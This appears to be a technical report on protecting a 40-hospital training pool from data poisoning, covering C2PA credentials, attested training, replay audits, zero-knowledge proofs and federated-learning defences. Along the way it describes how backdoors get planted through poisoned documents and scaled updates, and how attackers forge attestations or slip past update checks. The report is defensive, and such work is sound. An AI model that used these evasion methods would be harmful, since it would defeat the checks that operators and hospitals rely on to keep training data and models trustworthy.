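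C2PA calls this kind of link a soft binding. It can help recover a lost manifest, but *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that an attacker who forges a match can attach a legitimate file's provenance to another file. An operator that recovers a manifest this way should obtain the original file and check its hash.

The current specification covers more than images, though unevenly:

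- **Text.** Version 2.3 added a way to embed a manifest in plain text, using characters that readers can't see. Many text-cleaning programs would delete them. If the operator's program doesn't, the operator should remove them itself after validation, so that the model doesn't train on them.
- **Tables.** A manifest can go inside a PDF or a file based on the ZIP format, which includes modern Excel spreadsheets. A plain table of comma-separated values would usually need an external manifest, which the operator stores separately.
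- **Scans.** The formats listed for embedding include JPEG, PNG and TIFF but not DICOM, the usual format for hospital scans, so these would need external manifests too.
- **Datasets and models.** A manifest can label a file as a dataset or a model, and can list the hash of every file in a collection.

An operator that only wants to protect a finished model from tampering would probably find the Model Signing standard simpler. C2PA's main advantage is that its ingredients can also link the model to its data.

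### The April 2026 critique

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. The team came mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and included a researcher from the NSA. They examined the specification, several validators and the product certification programme, and analysed the core protocols mathematically.

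They point out that the specification makes only two security claims. A validator should detect tampering with the credentials, and it should detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that any such system needs three more properties:

- The camera and the validator should agree on the time of signing.
- Validators that use the same version and the same trust lists should reach the same verdict.
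- Validators should detect a change anywhere in the file.

They found that C2PA currently achieves none of the five. The most damaging problem is that validators don't have to check whether the issuer has revoked a certificate, so an attacker can keep using a compromised key. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

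Timestamps are unreliable for a different reason. An independent service can sign a statement of when the camera made its signature, but nothing in the camera's signed data refers to that statement, so an attacker can swap it for another. The team also changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, which had put its location data in the exclusion range. A certified validator displayed the false location without a warning.

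Credentials can also expire. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Under the specification, validators can check a signature indefinitely if it has a trusted timestamp, but timestamps are optional.

C2PA's certification programme should catch products that break the rules. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes it as verifying that cameras, validators and certificate authorities conform to the specification. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products and does not examine how the products work.

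The coalition doesn't appear to have published a reply to the critique. In an earlier explainer, C2PA (2025) defended its preference for established, "battle-tested" technologies. The critics agree that the underlying cryptography is sound, but object to how C2PA has combined it.

Changes to the specification are the closest thing to a response to the concerns raised by Golaszewski and colleagues. They report that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. Version 2.3 lets a manifest declare which version of the specification it follows, which should reduce contradictory verdicts. However, it also allows exclusion ranges in another type of hashing, which moves away from protecting the whole file.

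The critique advises against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. A data pool is in a somewhat better position because its operator chooses the validator. The operator can require revocation checks, use the same program for every file, and reject files that exclude anything except the manifest. If the operator validates each file on arrival and logs the result, expired certificates and altered timestamps matter much less.

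### How many files have credentials?

Files often lose their credentials before they reach a dataset. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them, according to Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The software engineer Goedecke gives the example of a picture that loses its manifest when someone sends it in a Facebook message and then downloads it again. Preserving manifests would cost platforms money, since each adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to a file.

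Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, propose a way to measure this loss. They define the durability of evidence as the probability that someone can still recover it after the processing a file is likely to go through. If nine in ten files keep their credentials on the way to the pool, durability is 0.9. For files sent through Facebook messages, it would be close to zero.

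Some platforms tell users when a picture came from AI. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) reports on an audit in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models. But these labels appear on the platform, so a dataset builder who downloads only the file may not get them.

IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news photographs, measures how many pictures on news sites still have credentials. Each month, its crawler takes the main picture from up to 20 recent articles per publisher. In the 1 November 2026 run, about 40 of 7,350 images from 477 publishers (0.54%) had C2PA credentials, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). The share was 0.22% in July, but a handful of publishers could account for the increase.

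IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) breaks down the July figure, which came from 15 images out of 6,845. Thirteen passed validation, one had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, more than any other signer, and four of the others came from IPTC's website. The OpenAI signatures show that a credential doesn't mean a camera took the picture.

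These figures cover only news sites and may not apply to the web as a whole. They also don't show how many pictures originally had credentials. In September, 89.3% of the images had no embedded metadata, and IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that it is hard to tell whether a publisher never included the data or something removed it later. A missing credential is almost no evidence of poisoning when nearly every legitimate picture lacks one.

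### Three admission rules

In a hypothetical example, an operator collects 1,000,000 images, of which 5% have valid credentials. The 5% figure is generous, at about nine times the share IPTC found. An attacker has added 250 poisoned images, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments with text. The operator could accept only images with credentials, give them more weight in training, or accept everything and log which images have them.

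The strict rule leaves 50,000 images and discards 950,000. It removes all 250 poisoned images if they have no credentials, but if the attacker has obtained valid credentials, all 250 stay and their share of the dataset rises from 0.025% to 0.5%. Losing clean images could also make some conditions easier to attack. A rare disease with 60 photographs would keep about three, which a few poisoned images could outnumber. The remaining images would come mainly from people with new cameras and from AI generators, so they would represent patients poorly.

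Suppose the weighting rule makes the training program pick images with credentials five times as often as the rest, with the total amount of training unchanged. The model then trains on each image without credentials about 17% less often. Its exposure to the poison is about the same as it would be with 208 poisoned images and no weighting, so the rule is unlikely to stop an attack. To reduce that equivalent to 100 poisoned images, the number that failed in the text experiments, the operator would have to pick images with credentials 31 times as often as the rest. The 50,000 images with credentials would then make up 62% of everything the model trained on.

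Giving credentialed images more weight also helps an attacker who has credentials. If the poisoned images were sampled at five times the normal rate, they would appear in training about as often as 1,042 ordinary images.

Logging C2PA credentials without excluding any images does not stop the attack, but it preserves evidence for tracing poison later. That evidence would otherwise be lost when the operator resizes the files.

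| Rule | Images kept | Effect if the poison has no credentials | Effect if the poison has valid credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only images with credentials | 50,000 | All 250 removed | 250 remain, at 0.5% of the data |
| Pick them five times as often | 1,000,000 | Equivalent to about 208 | Equivalent to about 1,042 |
| Log only | 1,000,000 | 250 remain, at 0.025% | 250 remain, at 0.025% |

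For most pools, it seems best to log credentials by default and require them only from contributors who can reliably provide them. If Hospital 17 has C2PA cameras and 99% of its photographs normally arrive with valid credentials, a batch of 250 without any is suspicious enough to justify a phone call, but the same batch from a clinic with old cameras would be normal. The operator would lose very little data this way, and an intruder at Hospital 17 could no longer just upload files from elsewhere.

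### Poisoned images with valid credentials

C2PA is most useful against someone who replaces an image after the camera has signed it, such as the buyer of an expired domain. If a published list recorded who signed each original, the user's software could reject a replacement from another signer. Unlike a hash check, this might still work after a legitimate edit, because the new manifest could link back to the original.

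C2PA credentials are much less useful when the attacker is the signer. Anyone can buy a Pixel 10 and take photographs with valid credentials. An attacker could submit genuine pictures of harmless moles with false diagnoses, and every picture would pass the credential check. A dishonest contributor could also remove a file's manifest and attach a new one with different assertions, an attack that *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* calls re-signing.

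An honest signer can also be deceived. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen just as it signs a photograph of a patient. Goedecke, citing Krawetz, who co-wrote the April critique, adds that someone with a camera development kit can easily make a camera sign an image it didn't take.

C2PA doesn't claim to prevent any of this. One of its guiding principles is that the specification should cover only whether provenance data belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering, not whether the data is "good" or "bad".

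Credentials may deter some insiders. If each of Hospital 17's cameras has its own certificate and the hospital records who borrows them, an employee who takes poisoned photographs leaves evidence. An outsider using a shop-bought phone has much less to fear, because the certificate identifies the manufacturer, not the photographer.

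## Attest the steps from data to model

Suppose every report in the 40-hospital pool arrives with a valid signature, and the operator logs all 1,000,000 of them. An engineer on the operator's team then copies 250 poisoned reports into the folder that the training program reads. The hospitals' signatures are still valid and the log is still correct, but the model trains on 1,000,250 reports. The finished model is a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at it which reports it was trained on.

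Under VAMP, the developer's manifest for the model would be wrong even if an honest person signed it, because that person wouldn't know about the extra reports. The operator needs evidence that the program trained on the logged reports and nothing else.

An attestation is a signed statement that a given process ran on given inputs. A party can sign one, or special hardware can supply one automatically. Without such hardware, an auditor can repeat part of the training, or the operator can prove mathematically that it trained the model correctly.

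### Remote attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment shields a program even from the computer's operating system and administrators. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running inside. *RFC 9334*, which defines a common vocabulary for remote attestation, gives the example of a healthcare system that might refuse to send patient records to a computer without first confirming the computer is in a good state.

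In the pool, an attested training run might go like this:

1. An auditor whom the hospitals trust reviews the training program and records its hash.
2. The operator starts the program in a trusted execution environment. The processor hashes the program as it loads, which gives a "launch measurement".
3. The program hashes every file it reads and, at the end, the finished model.
4. The auditor sends a new random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
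5. The processor signs a report containing the launch measurement, the random number and the program's hashes. Its signing key comes with a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.
6. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

*RFC 9334* calls the computer the attester, its signed report the evidence, and the auditor the verifier. The hospitals are relying parties, because they act on the auditor's verdict without examining the evidence themselves.

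The processor measures only the program. The link to the data comes from step 3, so it is only as reliable as the program's code. A program that hashed one folder and trained on another would still get a valid report, which is why the review in step 1 matters so much.

### How Atlas ties a model to its data

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, extend this idea to every step between the raw data and the finished model. They work at Intel Labs, and their prototype uses TDX, Intel's trusted execution environment.

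A small program called the attestation client produces the attestations. It runs in the systems of whichever company processes the data or trains the model. For each step, the client hashes all the inputs and outputs, records the settings, and signs the hashes and settings with a key that the trusted execution environment generated. Each attestation also contains the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so someone can trace the model back to the original files.

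A transparency service stores the attestations in an append-only log. It also stores "golden values", the expected hashes of approved datasets, programs and models.

A verifier checks a model in three stages. It first confirms that the expected parties signed the records and that each file matches its golden value. It then examines the hardware's reports to see whether the approved programs ran. Finally, it follows the chain back as far as its own rules require.

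If the engineer copies 250 reports into the training folder, the hash of the training set will no longer match the attested output of the previous step. If the engineer adds them earlier, while the operator converts the files, 250 inputs will lack a hospital's signature. The engineer could also rewrite the conversion program to generate the reports, but this would change the program's hash. The attack would then succeed only if colleagues approved the new version without reading it carefully, making its hash a golden value.

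The team tested Atlas by fine-tuning two models: BERT, a fairly small language model, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The reranker ran on ordinary Intel server processors, with base models of about 2 billion parameters. Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training in every test, mainly from creating manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and reusing earlier results cut it by up to half.

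These figures are preliminary. The paper gives one upper limit for both jobs instead of measuring each separately, and it does not test its security argument against a real attacker. It leaves training across several machines to future work, although developers normally train large models that way.

Atlas also lacked full support for attesting GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training. Nvidia's newer GPUs can attest to their own state, but they still depend on a trusted execution environment in the main processor, as *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains for the H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protection slowed the newer B200 by 1–3% when it ran a finished model, but by 30–40% with standard software settings. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which sells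 this kind of protection. Part of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, so protection might slow training on many GPUs by more than these figures.

### What Atlas assumes

Atlas assumes that the transparency service and the verifiers are honest. This is a big assumption if the operator runs the service itself, because an engineer who can change the golden values can make the 250 extra reports look approved. It would be much safer for the hospitals to choose an independent organisation to run it.

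Atlas also assumes that the hardware and cryptography work correctly and have no known flaws, and that everyone keeps their keys secure. It doesn't try to prevent physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from indirect signs such as patterns of memory use. Recent research has made these exclusions look more serious.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack disclosed in October 2025. The researchers built a device for under $1,000 that observes traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with one of these keys can sign a report for any program on any computer, even one with no protection. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running GPU work unprotected, by presenting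 an attestation from a different computer.

The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system, as Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, appeared a few weeks earlier, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that they targeted systems with an older type of memory.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device with $159 worth of parts that someone can install in minutes. After that single visit, the attacker needs only software. On Intel TDX, the team gave a rogue program the launch measurement of a trusted one. The processor then signed an otherwise valid report that described the wrong program.

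Another attack from the same month doesn't require physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) targets SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX. Someone who controls the hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines, can use the attack to change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

The connection to an attested machine can also be a weak point. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that an attacker can make a user check a genuine server but send the data to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A hospital could therefore upload patient records to a compromised server even after checking a genuine one.

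Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like TEE.fail outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel has also indicated that an update can't fix the memory encryption in current processors. Chuang and colleagues suggest confirming that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting reports only from a list of known processors. A list is particularly useful because an attacker could otherwise buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to forge reports about the operator's training run.

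These attacks make a valid report weaker evidence than it used to be. The report shows that the approved program ran, unless somebody tampered with the machine or stole a key. How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the servers. If the operator trains in its own server room, the staff whom attestation is meant to check may be able to install a device. If it rents machines from a cloud company, a dishonest engineer would probably need an accomplice there. Attestation is still a serious obstacle for engineers who can only log in remotely, and the risk of leaving a mismatch in the log should deter some of them.

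### Replaying part of the training

An auditor who doesn't trust the hardware can repeat some of the training. To allow this, the operator saves a training transcript, which contains the data in the order used, the settings, and checkpoints from throughout the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains that the auditor can't repeat all of the training because it would cost as much as the original run and the developer probably wouldn't want to hand over the data.

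Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose checking samples. Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps over 18,000 steps. To check one segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the data the developer declared, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint:

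error = ‖R − S‖ / ½(‖R − B‖ + ‖S − B‖)

Here B is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, S is the saved checkpoint at the end, and R is the auditor's result. The bars mean the distance between two sets of parameters. The error is the distance between S and R as a share of the distance training moved the model from B to S. It is rarely zero because small hardware differences make each run slightly different, so the auditor must allow some tolerance.

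Replaying training takes a lot of compute, so the team also developed less demanding tests for every segment. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and this advantage gradually fades. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the declared data, the developer probably didn't use that data. Testing 1% of the examples in each segment and running the paper's other new checks took 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

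A dishonest developer might also search for a harmless-looking dataset that could have produced the same model. To prevent this, the method calculates the random seed from the hashes of all the training examples. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data, so changing one letter in one document changes both.

The tests that need little computation can reveal missing data but not secret additions, because the auditor doesn't have the extra documents to test. Replaying revealed additions when Choi and colleagues increased one segment's data by 5% with computer code or by 50% with ordinary web text. However, they say their method would miss a modest addition in a few segments and can't yet detect backdoors.

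This is a serious limitation for the pool. Suppose the transcript has 20 segments of 50,000 reports and the auditor replays two. If the engineer put all 250 extra reports in one segment, the auditor would have a 10% chance of choosing it. Even if the auditor did, the extra reports would increase that segment's data by only 0.5%, a tenth of the smallest addition in the experiments. If the engineer spread them evenly, every segment would contain 12 or 13, but their effect could be indistinguishable from the hardware differences.

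More exact replays would help. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites later work on making training repeatable enough to audit. If replays could reproduce the original training exactly, even one extra report in the chosen segment would normally be noticeable.

The auditor must also see the training data and the model, which is a problem when the data include patient records. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust. Their method excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody knows the training data in advance.

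### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator could use one to prove that a certain training algorithm, run on a certain dataset, produced a certain model, while keeping the reports and the model's parameters secret.

The operator first publishes commitments to the dataset and the model. A commitment hides its contents and prevents the operator from changing them later. The operator then expresses the training calculations as polynomials, and the verifier checks them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier chooses among N possible points, a false calculation passes a check with probability at most d/N. N can have more than 70 digits, which makes this probability practically zero.

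Such a proof is quick to check but takes much more computation to create. The largest model for which researchers have proved real training steps appears to have 13 billion parameters. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small adapter. For the 13-billion-parameter version of the open model OPT, proving one step on one example took 249 seconds on a single A100 GPU, and the commitments took another 554 seconds. Verification took less than four seconds.

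At that rate, proving one pass over the pool's 1,000,000 reports would take about 25 years on one GPU. A fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples would take about nine days. These are rough estimates, because the operator could use more GPUs and might be able to reuse some of the commitments.

Researchers have so far proved full training only for much smaller models. Liang and colleagues list 882 seconds per training step for Kaizen, a system tested on an image model with 10.1 million parameters. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) report in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that another system, zkDL, needs less than a second per step for a network of about the same size.

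In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model did on it. Committing first stops the developer from preparing the model for a known test. The paper reports a proving time of 131 seconds at 13 billion parameters, but this isn't comparable with times for proving training, because the proof doesn't show which data trained the model. A backdoored model would pass as long as the auditor's text didn't contain the trigger.

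Balan and colleagues say that current pipelines also can't fully verify how developers turn raw data into a training set, and they know of no system that covers the whole process from raw data to the model's answers. The engineer in the example works at this stage, before training starts. Balan and colleagues describe a proposal in which the developer also proves that it has valid signatures for the training data. The hospitals' signatures could then become part of the proof without anybody seeing the reports. The developer would still have to reveal the model's design, because the verifier needs it to check the calculations.

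### The same 250 reports before and after intake

All three methods need the hospitals' signed records as a reference. If the engineer openly adds the 250 reports to the official dataset, the operator can truthfully show by attestation, replay or proof that it trained on 1,000,250 documents. Somebody still has to notice that the hospitals sent only 1,000,000, and the table assumes that the auditor makes this comparison.

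| Method | Cost | Who sees the data? | Whom must the hospitals trust? | Does it expose 250 reports added after intake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware, as in Atlas | Less than 8% extra in two fine-tuning jobs | The approved programs; the auditor needs only hashes | The chip maker, anyone with access to the servers, the transparency service and the auditor | Yes, unless someone forges the report or the approved program is malicious |
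| Replaying samples, as Choi and colleagues propose | 1.3% extra for the cheap tests, plus the cost of each replay | The auditor, who also sees the model | The auditor, to keep the data secret and choose segments unpredictably | Probably not |
| Zero-knowledge proof, as in *zkLoRA* | About 13 minutes per example for a 13-billion-parameter model | Nobody outside the operator | The cryptography and the software that implements it | Yes, if the proof also covers the processing before training |

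None of these methods exposes the same 250 reports if Hospital 17's data manager submits them at intake. They are among the 1,000,000 that the hospitals signed, so a perfect proof would show that the operator trained the model as intended, on data that included the poison. Attestation doesn't directly deter the data manager either, but it makes blaming the operator's staff later harder, because the operator can show that its staff added nothing.

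For now, trusted hardware is the most practical choice for a pool of this size, preferably on rented machines and with an independent transparency service. An operator that can't arrange this can have someone outside the training team hash the dataset just before each run and compare the hash with the intake log. This would catch an engineer who added the reports before the check, but not one who added them afterwards.

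## Check contributors when only model updates are shared

An operator can hash a dataset before training only if it holds the dataset. Suppose the 40 hospitals keep their reports and use federated learning instead. Each hospital trains on its own computers and sends the operator a long list of numbers. The operator can't connect these numbers to any report, even if the list has a valid signature. The numbers may look much the same whether they came from 25,000 genuine reports or from an intruder who made them up.

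### One round of federated averaging

At the start of a round, the operator sends the current model to the hospitals. Each hospital trains the model on its own reports, then subtracts the version it received from the version it ended up with. The difference is its update. The operator averages the updates, giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and adds the result to the old model:

new model = G + Σ (n_k / n) × u_k

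Here G is the current model, u_k is the update from hospital k, n_k is the number of reports that hospital trained on, and n is the total number of reports across all hospitals. The hospitals then train again from the new model, and the cycle often repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

In a toy example, four hospitals have 25,000 reports each, so each has a weight of one quarter. Their model has only two parameters, currently (1.0, 2.0). Hospital 3 sends the update (0.3, 0.4), Hospital 8 sends (0.4, 0.3), Hospital 17 sends (0, 0.5) and Hospital 29 sends (0.5, 0). These add up to (1.2, 1.2), and a quarter of that is (0.3, 0.3), so the new parameters are (1.3, 2.3).

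Each hospital's weight depends on how many reports it says it has. If Hospital 17 claimed to have 225,000 reports, its weight would rise from 25% to 75%. The operator can't count the reports, so it is safer to use a number agreed when the hospital registered.

### One scaled update, with and without clipping

An intruder who controls Hospital 17's training software can skip the training and send any numbers as its update. The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and each honest update above has a length of 0.5. Suppose the intruder sends (0, −10), which is 20 times as long.

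Clipping limits this. The operator sets a maximum length S and multiplies any longer update by S divided by its length. With S at 0.5, the intruder's update shrinks to (0, −0.5).

| Hospital 17 sends | Average update | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest update (0, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.3) | (1.3, 2.3) |
| Scaled attack (0, −10) | (0.3, −2.325) | (1.3, −0.325) |
| The same attack after clipping | (0.3, 0.05) | (1.3, 2.05) |

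Without clipping, one intruder among four hospitals determines where the second parameter moves. Clipping limits the intruder to slowing that parameter's progress, though an intruder who returns every round can keep pushing it.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) used scaled updates to plant backdoors. In its image experiment, 100 contributors trained a model, with ten taking part in each round. After one attacker sent a scaled update in a single round, the backdoor's success rate jumped to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while the model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Poisoning the data without scaling the update failed in the same test because the other updates cancelled most of its effect.

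A backdoor lasts much longer if the attacker inserts it when the model has nearly stopped improving, because honest updates then mostly cancel each other out. Earlier in training, honest updates are large and soon overwrite it. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade over later rounds, and considers replacing the whole model in this way less realistic in practice.

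### Averages that resist outliers

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that gives unusual updates less influence. The median is the simplest example. In the scaled attack, the four values for the second parameter are −10, 0, 0.3 and 0.4. Their average is −2.325, but their median is 0.15, and it would still be 0.15 if the intruder sent −1,000. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum, a more elaborate rule, selects the update that lies closest to its neighbours.

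But honest hospitals can be outliers too. A children's hospital has unusual X-rays, and a rule that ignores its updates makes the model worse for children. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared several rules on an image task with 1,000 contributors whose data differed. Plain averaging and clipping both reached 86.6% accuracy, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%.

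Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that predicts the next word someone will type. Using the median lowered its accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. Krum made their backdoor easier to plant, because it tends to select updates that stay close to the current model, and an attacker can send one that does.

### How many contributors does an attacker need?

The next-word model had about 80,000 contributors, each represented by one Reddit user's posts, with 100 taking part in each round. An attacker who controlled eight of them, or 0.01%, achieved an average backdoor success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. An attacker who could only poison data needed far more contributors, but the paper gives the number as 400 in one place and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another.

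Shejwalkar and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that real federated systems are very hard to poison. They object that researchers often assume an attacker controls as many as 25% of contributors. For Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% of contributors a realistic upper limit for poisoning data and 0.01% for tampering with updates, because tampering requires breaking into the software on each phone. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones. At the paper's price of about $25 each, buying them would cost an attacker $2.5 million before starting the attack.

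They then measured how much general damage an attacker could do at these levels if the operator used plain averaging:

| Task | Accuracy with no attack | 0.1% of contributors poison their data | 0.01% tamper with their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper is inconsistent about the handwriting task, as its results section puts the loss from tampering at about two percentage points instead of ten. Either way, clipping or another robust rule reduced the losses to one point or less on all three tasks. In most settings, the loss stayed below one point even when the attacker controlled 1% of contributors.

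Random selection explains part of this. If 0.1% of phones are compromised and the operator picks 50 for each round, about 95% of rounds include no compromised phone.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only general damage. Their argument about realistic numbers doesn't rule out the backdoor, since eight contributors in 80,000 is 0.01%, the share they consider realistic for tampering. Clipping is a better reason for optimism, because when Bagdasaryan and colleagues added it along with random noise, the attacker needed about 5% of the contributors in a round, or 50 out of 1,000. Limits strict enough to stop the backdoor also made the model much less accurate. The two thresholds aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average over many rounds and the other is a result after a single round. Still, 5% of a billion phones is 50 million,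 more than most attackers could control.

These percentages offer hospitals little reassurance. An attacker can't compromise as little as 0.01% of a 40-member federation, because one hospital is already 2.5% of it. In a group of four centres, like the Cancer AI Alliance, one centre is 25%. Hospitals also normally take part in every round, so the attacker doesn't have to wait to be selected.

Shejwalkar and colleagues did consider federations of up to 100 organisations, and found poisoned data completely ineffective there. But they again measured only general damage, and they assumed that the poison came from some of the people whose data an organisation collects, not from the organisation itself. They didn't test tampered updates in this setting. They argue that such attacks are unlikely because banks and hospitals are bound by contract and use professionally maintained software, and because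 an intruder would have to go unnoticed for a long time.

This argument is fairly convincing for general damage, which takes many rounds. It is weaker for backdoors, because one round was enough in the image experiment. Professionally maintained projects can also be compromised, as when the Miasma attackers got malicious files into a Microsoft project through a single contributor's account.

In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) had 30 contributors fine-tune language models with up to 410 million parameters. Two contributors trained on text that carried a hidden statistical pattern. The pattern was still detectable in the larger models after plain averaging with the other 28 contributors. It wasn't a backdoor, so this evidence is indirect and doesn't give a threshold for an attack. The finding that about 250 documents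 can backdoor a model comes from pooled text, and may not apply when each hospital trains separately.

### Fake contributors and FoolsGold

A threshold set as a share of contributors is reliable only if the contributors are real. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already dealt with Sybil attacks. If an attacker registered ten fictitious hospitals alongside the 40 real ones, it would control 20% of the federation without breaking into any real hospital's systems.

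*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) proposes FoolsGold, a defence for operators who can't rely on identity checks. The operator adds up each contributor's past updates, compares the directions of the totals, and gives less weight to contributors whose totals point in almost the same direction. The operator doesn't need to know how many attackers there are.

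FoolsGold assumes that fake contributors behave alike because they share a goal, while honest ones differ because their data differ. Both assumptions can fail. The directions of updates are usually compared using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the toy example, the honest updates from Hospitals 3 and 8 have a similarity of 0.96, while the intruder's update has a similarity of 0 or less with all the others. FoolsGold would therefore reduce the weight of the two honest hospitals but not that of the intruder.

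Real updates contain millions of numbers and can differ in more ways, so honest hospitals' updates would rarely look this similar. But two hospitals in the same chain, with the same scanners and similar patients, might send updates that do. FoolsGold would also miss a lone attacker, whose updates have no close match, and an attacker with several fake hospitals could evade it by deliberately making their updates differ. For a federation of 40 hospitals, checking that each one exists is easier and more reliable. FoolsGold makes more sense for an open system that anyone can join.

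### Secure aggregation hides the culprit

FoolsGold, clipping by the operator and most robust rules require access to individual updates, which can reveal information about the data behind them. Secure aggregation solves this privacy problem by letting the operator learn only the total of the updates.

A common method uses masks that cancel out. Suppose three hospitals each contribute a single number. Every pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its contribution and the other subtracts from its own.

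| Hospital | True update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | +70, +20 | 93 |
| 8 | 5 | −70, +45 | −20 |
| 17 | 4 | −20, −45 | −61 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The operator gets the correct total of 12 but can't work out any hospital's own number. If an intruder at Hospital 17 contributes 400 instead of 4, the hospital sends 335 and the total becomes 408. The operator can see that something is wrong but can't tell which hospital caused it, because the masks are random and 335 is no more suspicious than 93.

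Secure aggregation therefore makes tracing much harder, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it makes their attack easier. Signatures don't fix this, because Hospital 17's signature would prove that it sent 335 but not what its update was before masking. In this simple version, Hospitals 3 and 8 could reveal the masks they shared with Hospital 17, and the operator could then recover the 400. The hospitals could agree in advance to do this after an incident, but two dishonest hospitals and a dishonest operator could use the same procedure to expose an honest hospital's update.

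Zero-knowledge proofs let the operator check some properties of an update without anyone seeing it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, describe a system in which each contributor proves that its hidden update is within a maximum length, contains no very large number, and points in roughly the same direction as a public reference. The operator rejects any update without valid proofs, which restores the protection of clipping.

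An attacker can still do harm within the limits. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, tuned attacks to get past four limits of this general kind. With the 110-million-parameter BERT, they turned a correct prediction into a wrong one in up to 32.0–37.5% of trials, depending on the limit, compared with 90.0% when there was no check. A small image model was far easier to attack, with a success rate of 89.5–99.5% despite the limits. The team reproduced only the acceptance rules of the earlier systems, not their full cryptography, but the rules are the relevant part here.

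### Random audits of local training

OPFL, the system that Su and colleagues propose, checks how a contributor produced its update instead of what the update looks like. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, each hospital hashes its training examples, together with secret random numbers, and publishes the root of a hash tree. It can't swap the examples later without detection. It also pays a deposit.
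2. In each round, the hospital trains on the examples it committed to and publishes a hash of its update.
3. Only then does the system choose at random which updates to audit. Since the hospital has already committed to its update, it can't behave well only when somebody is watching.
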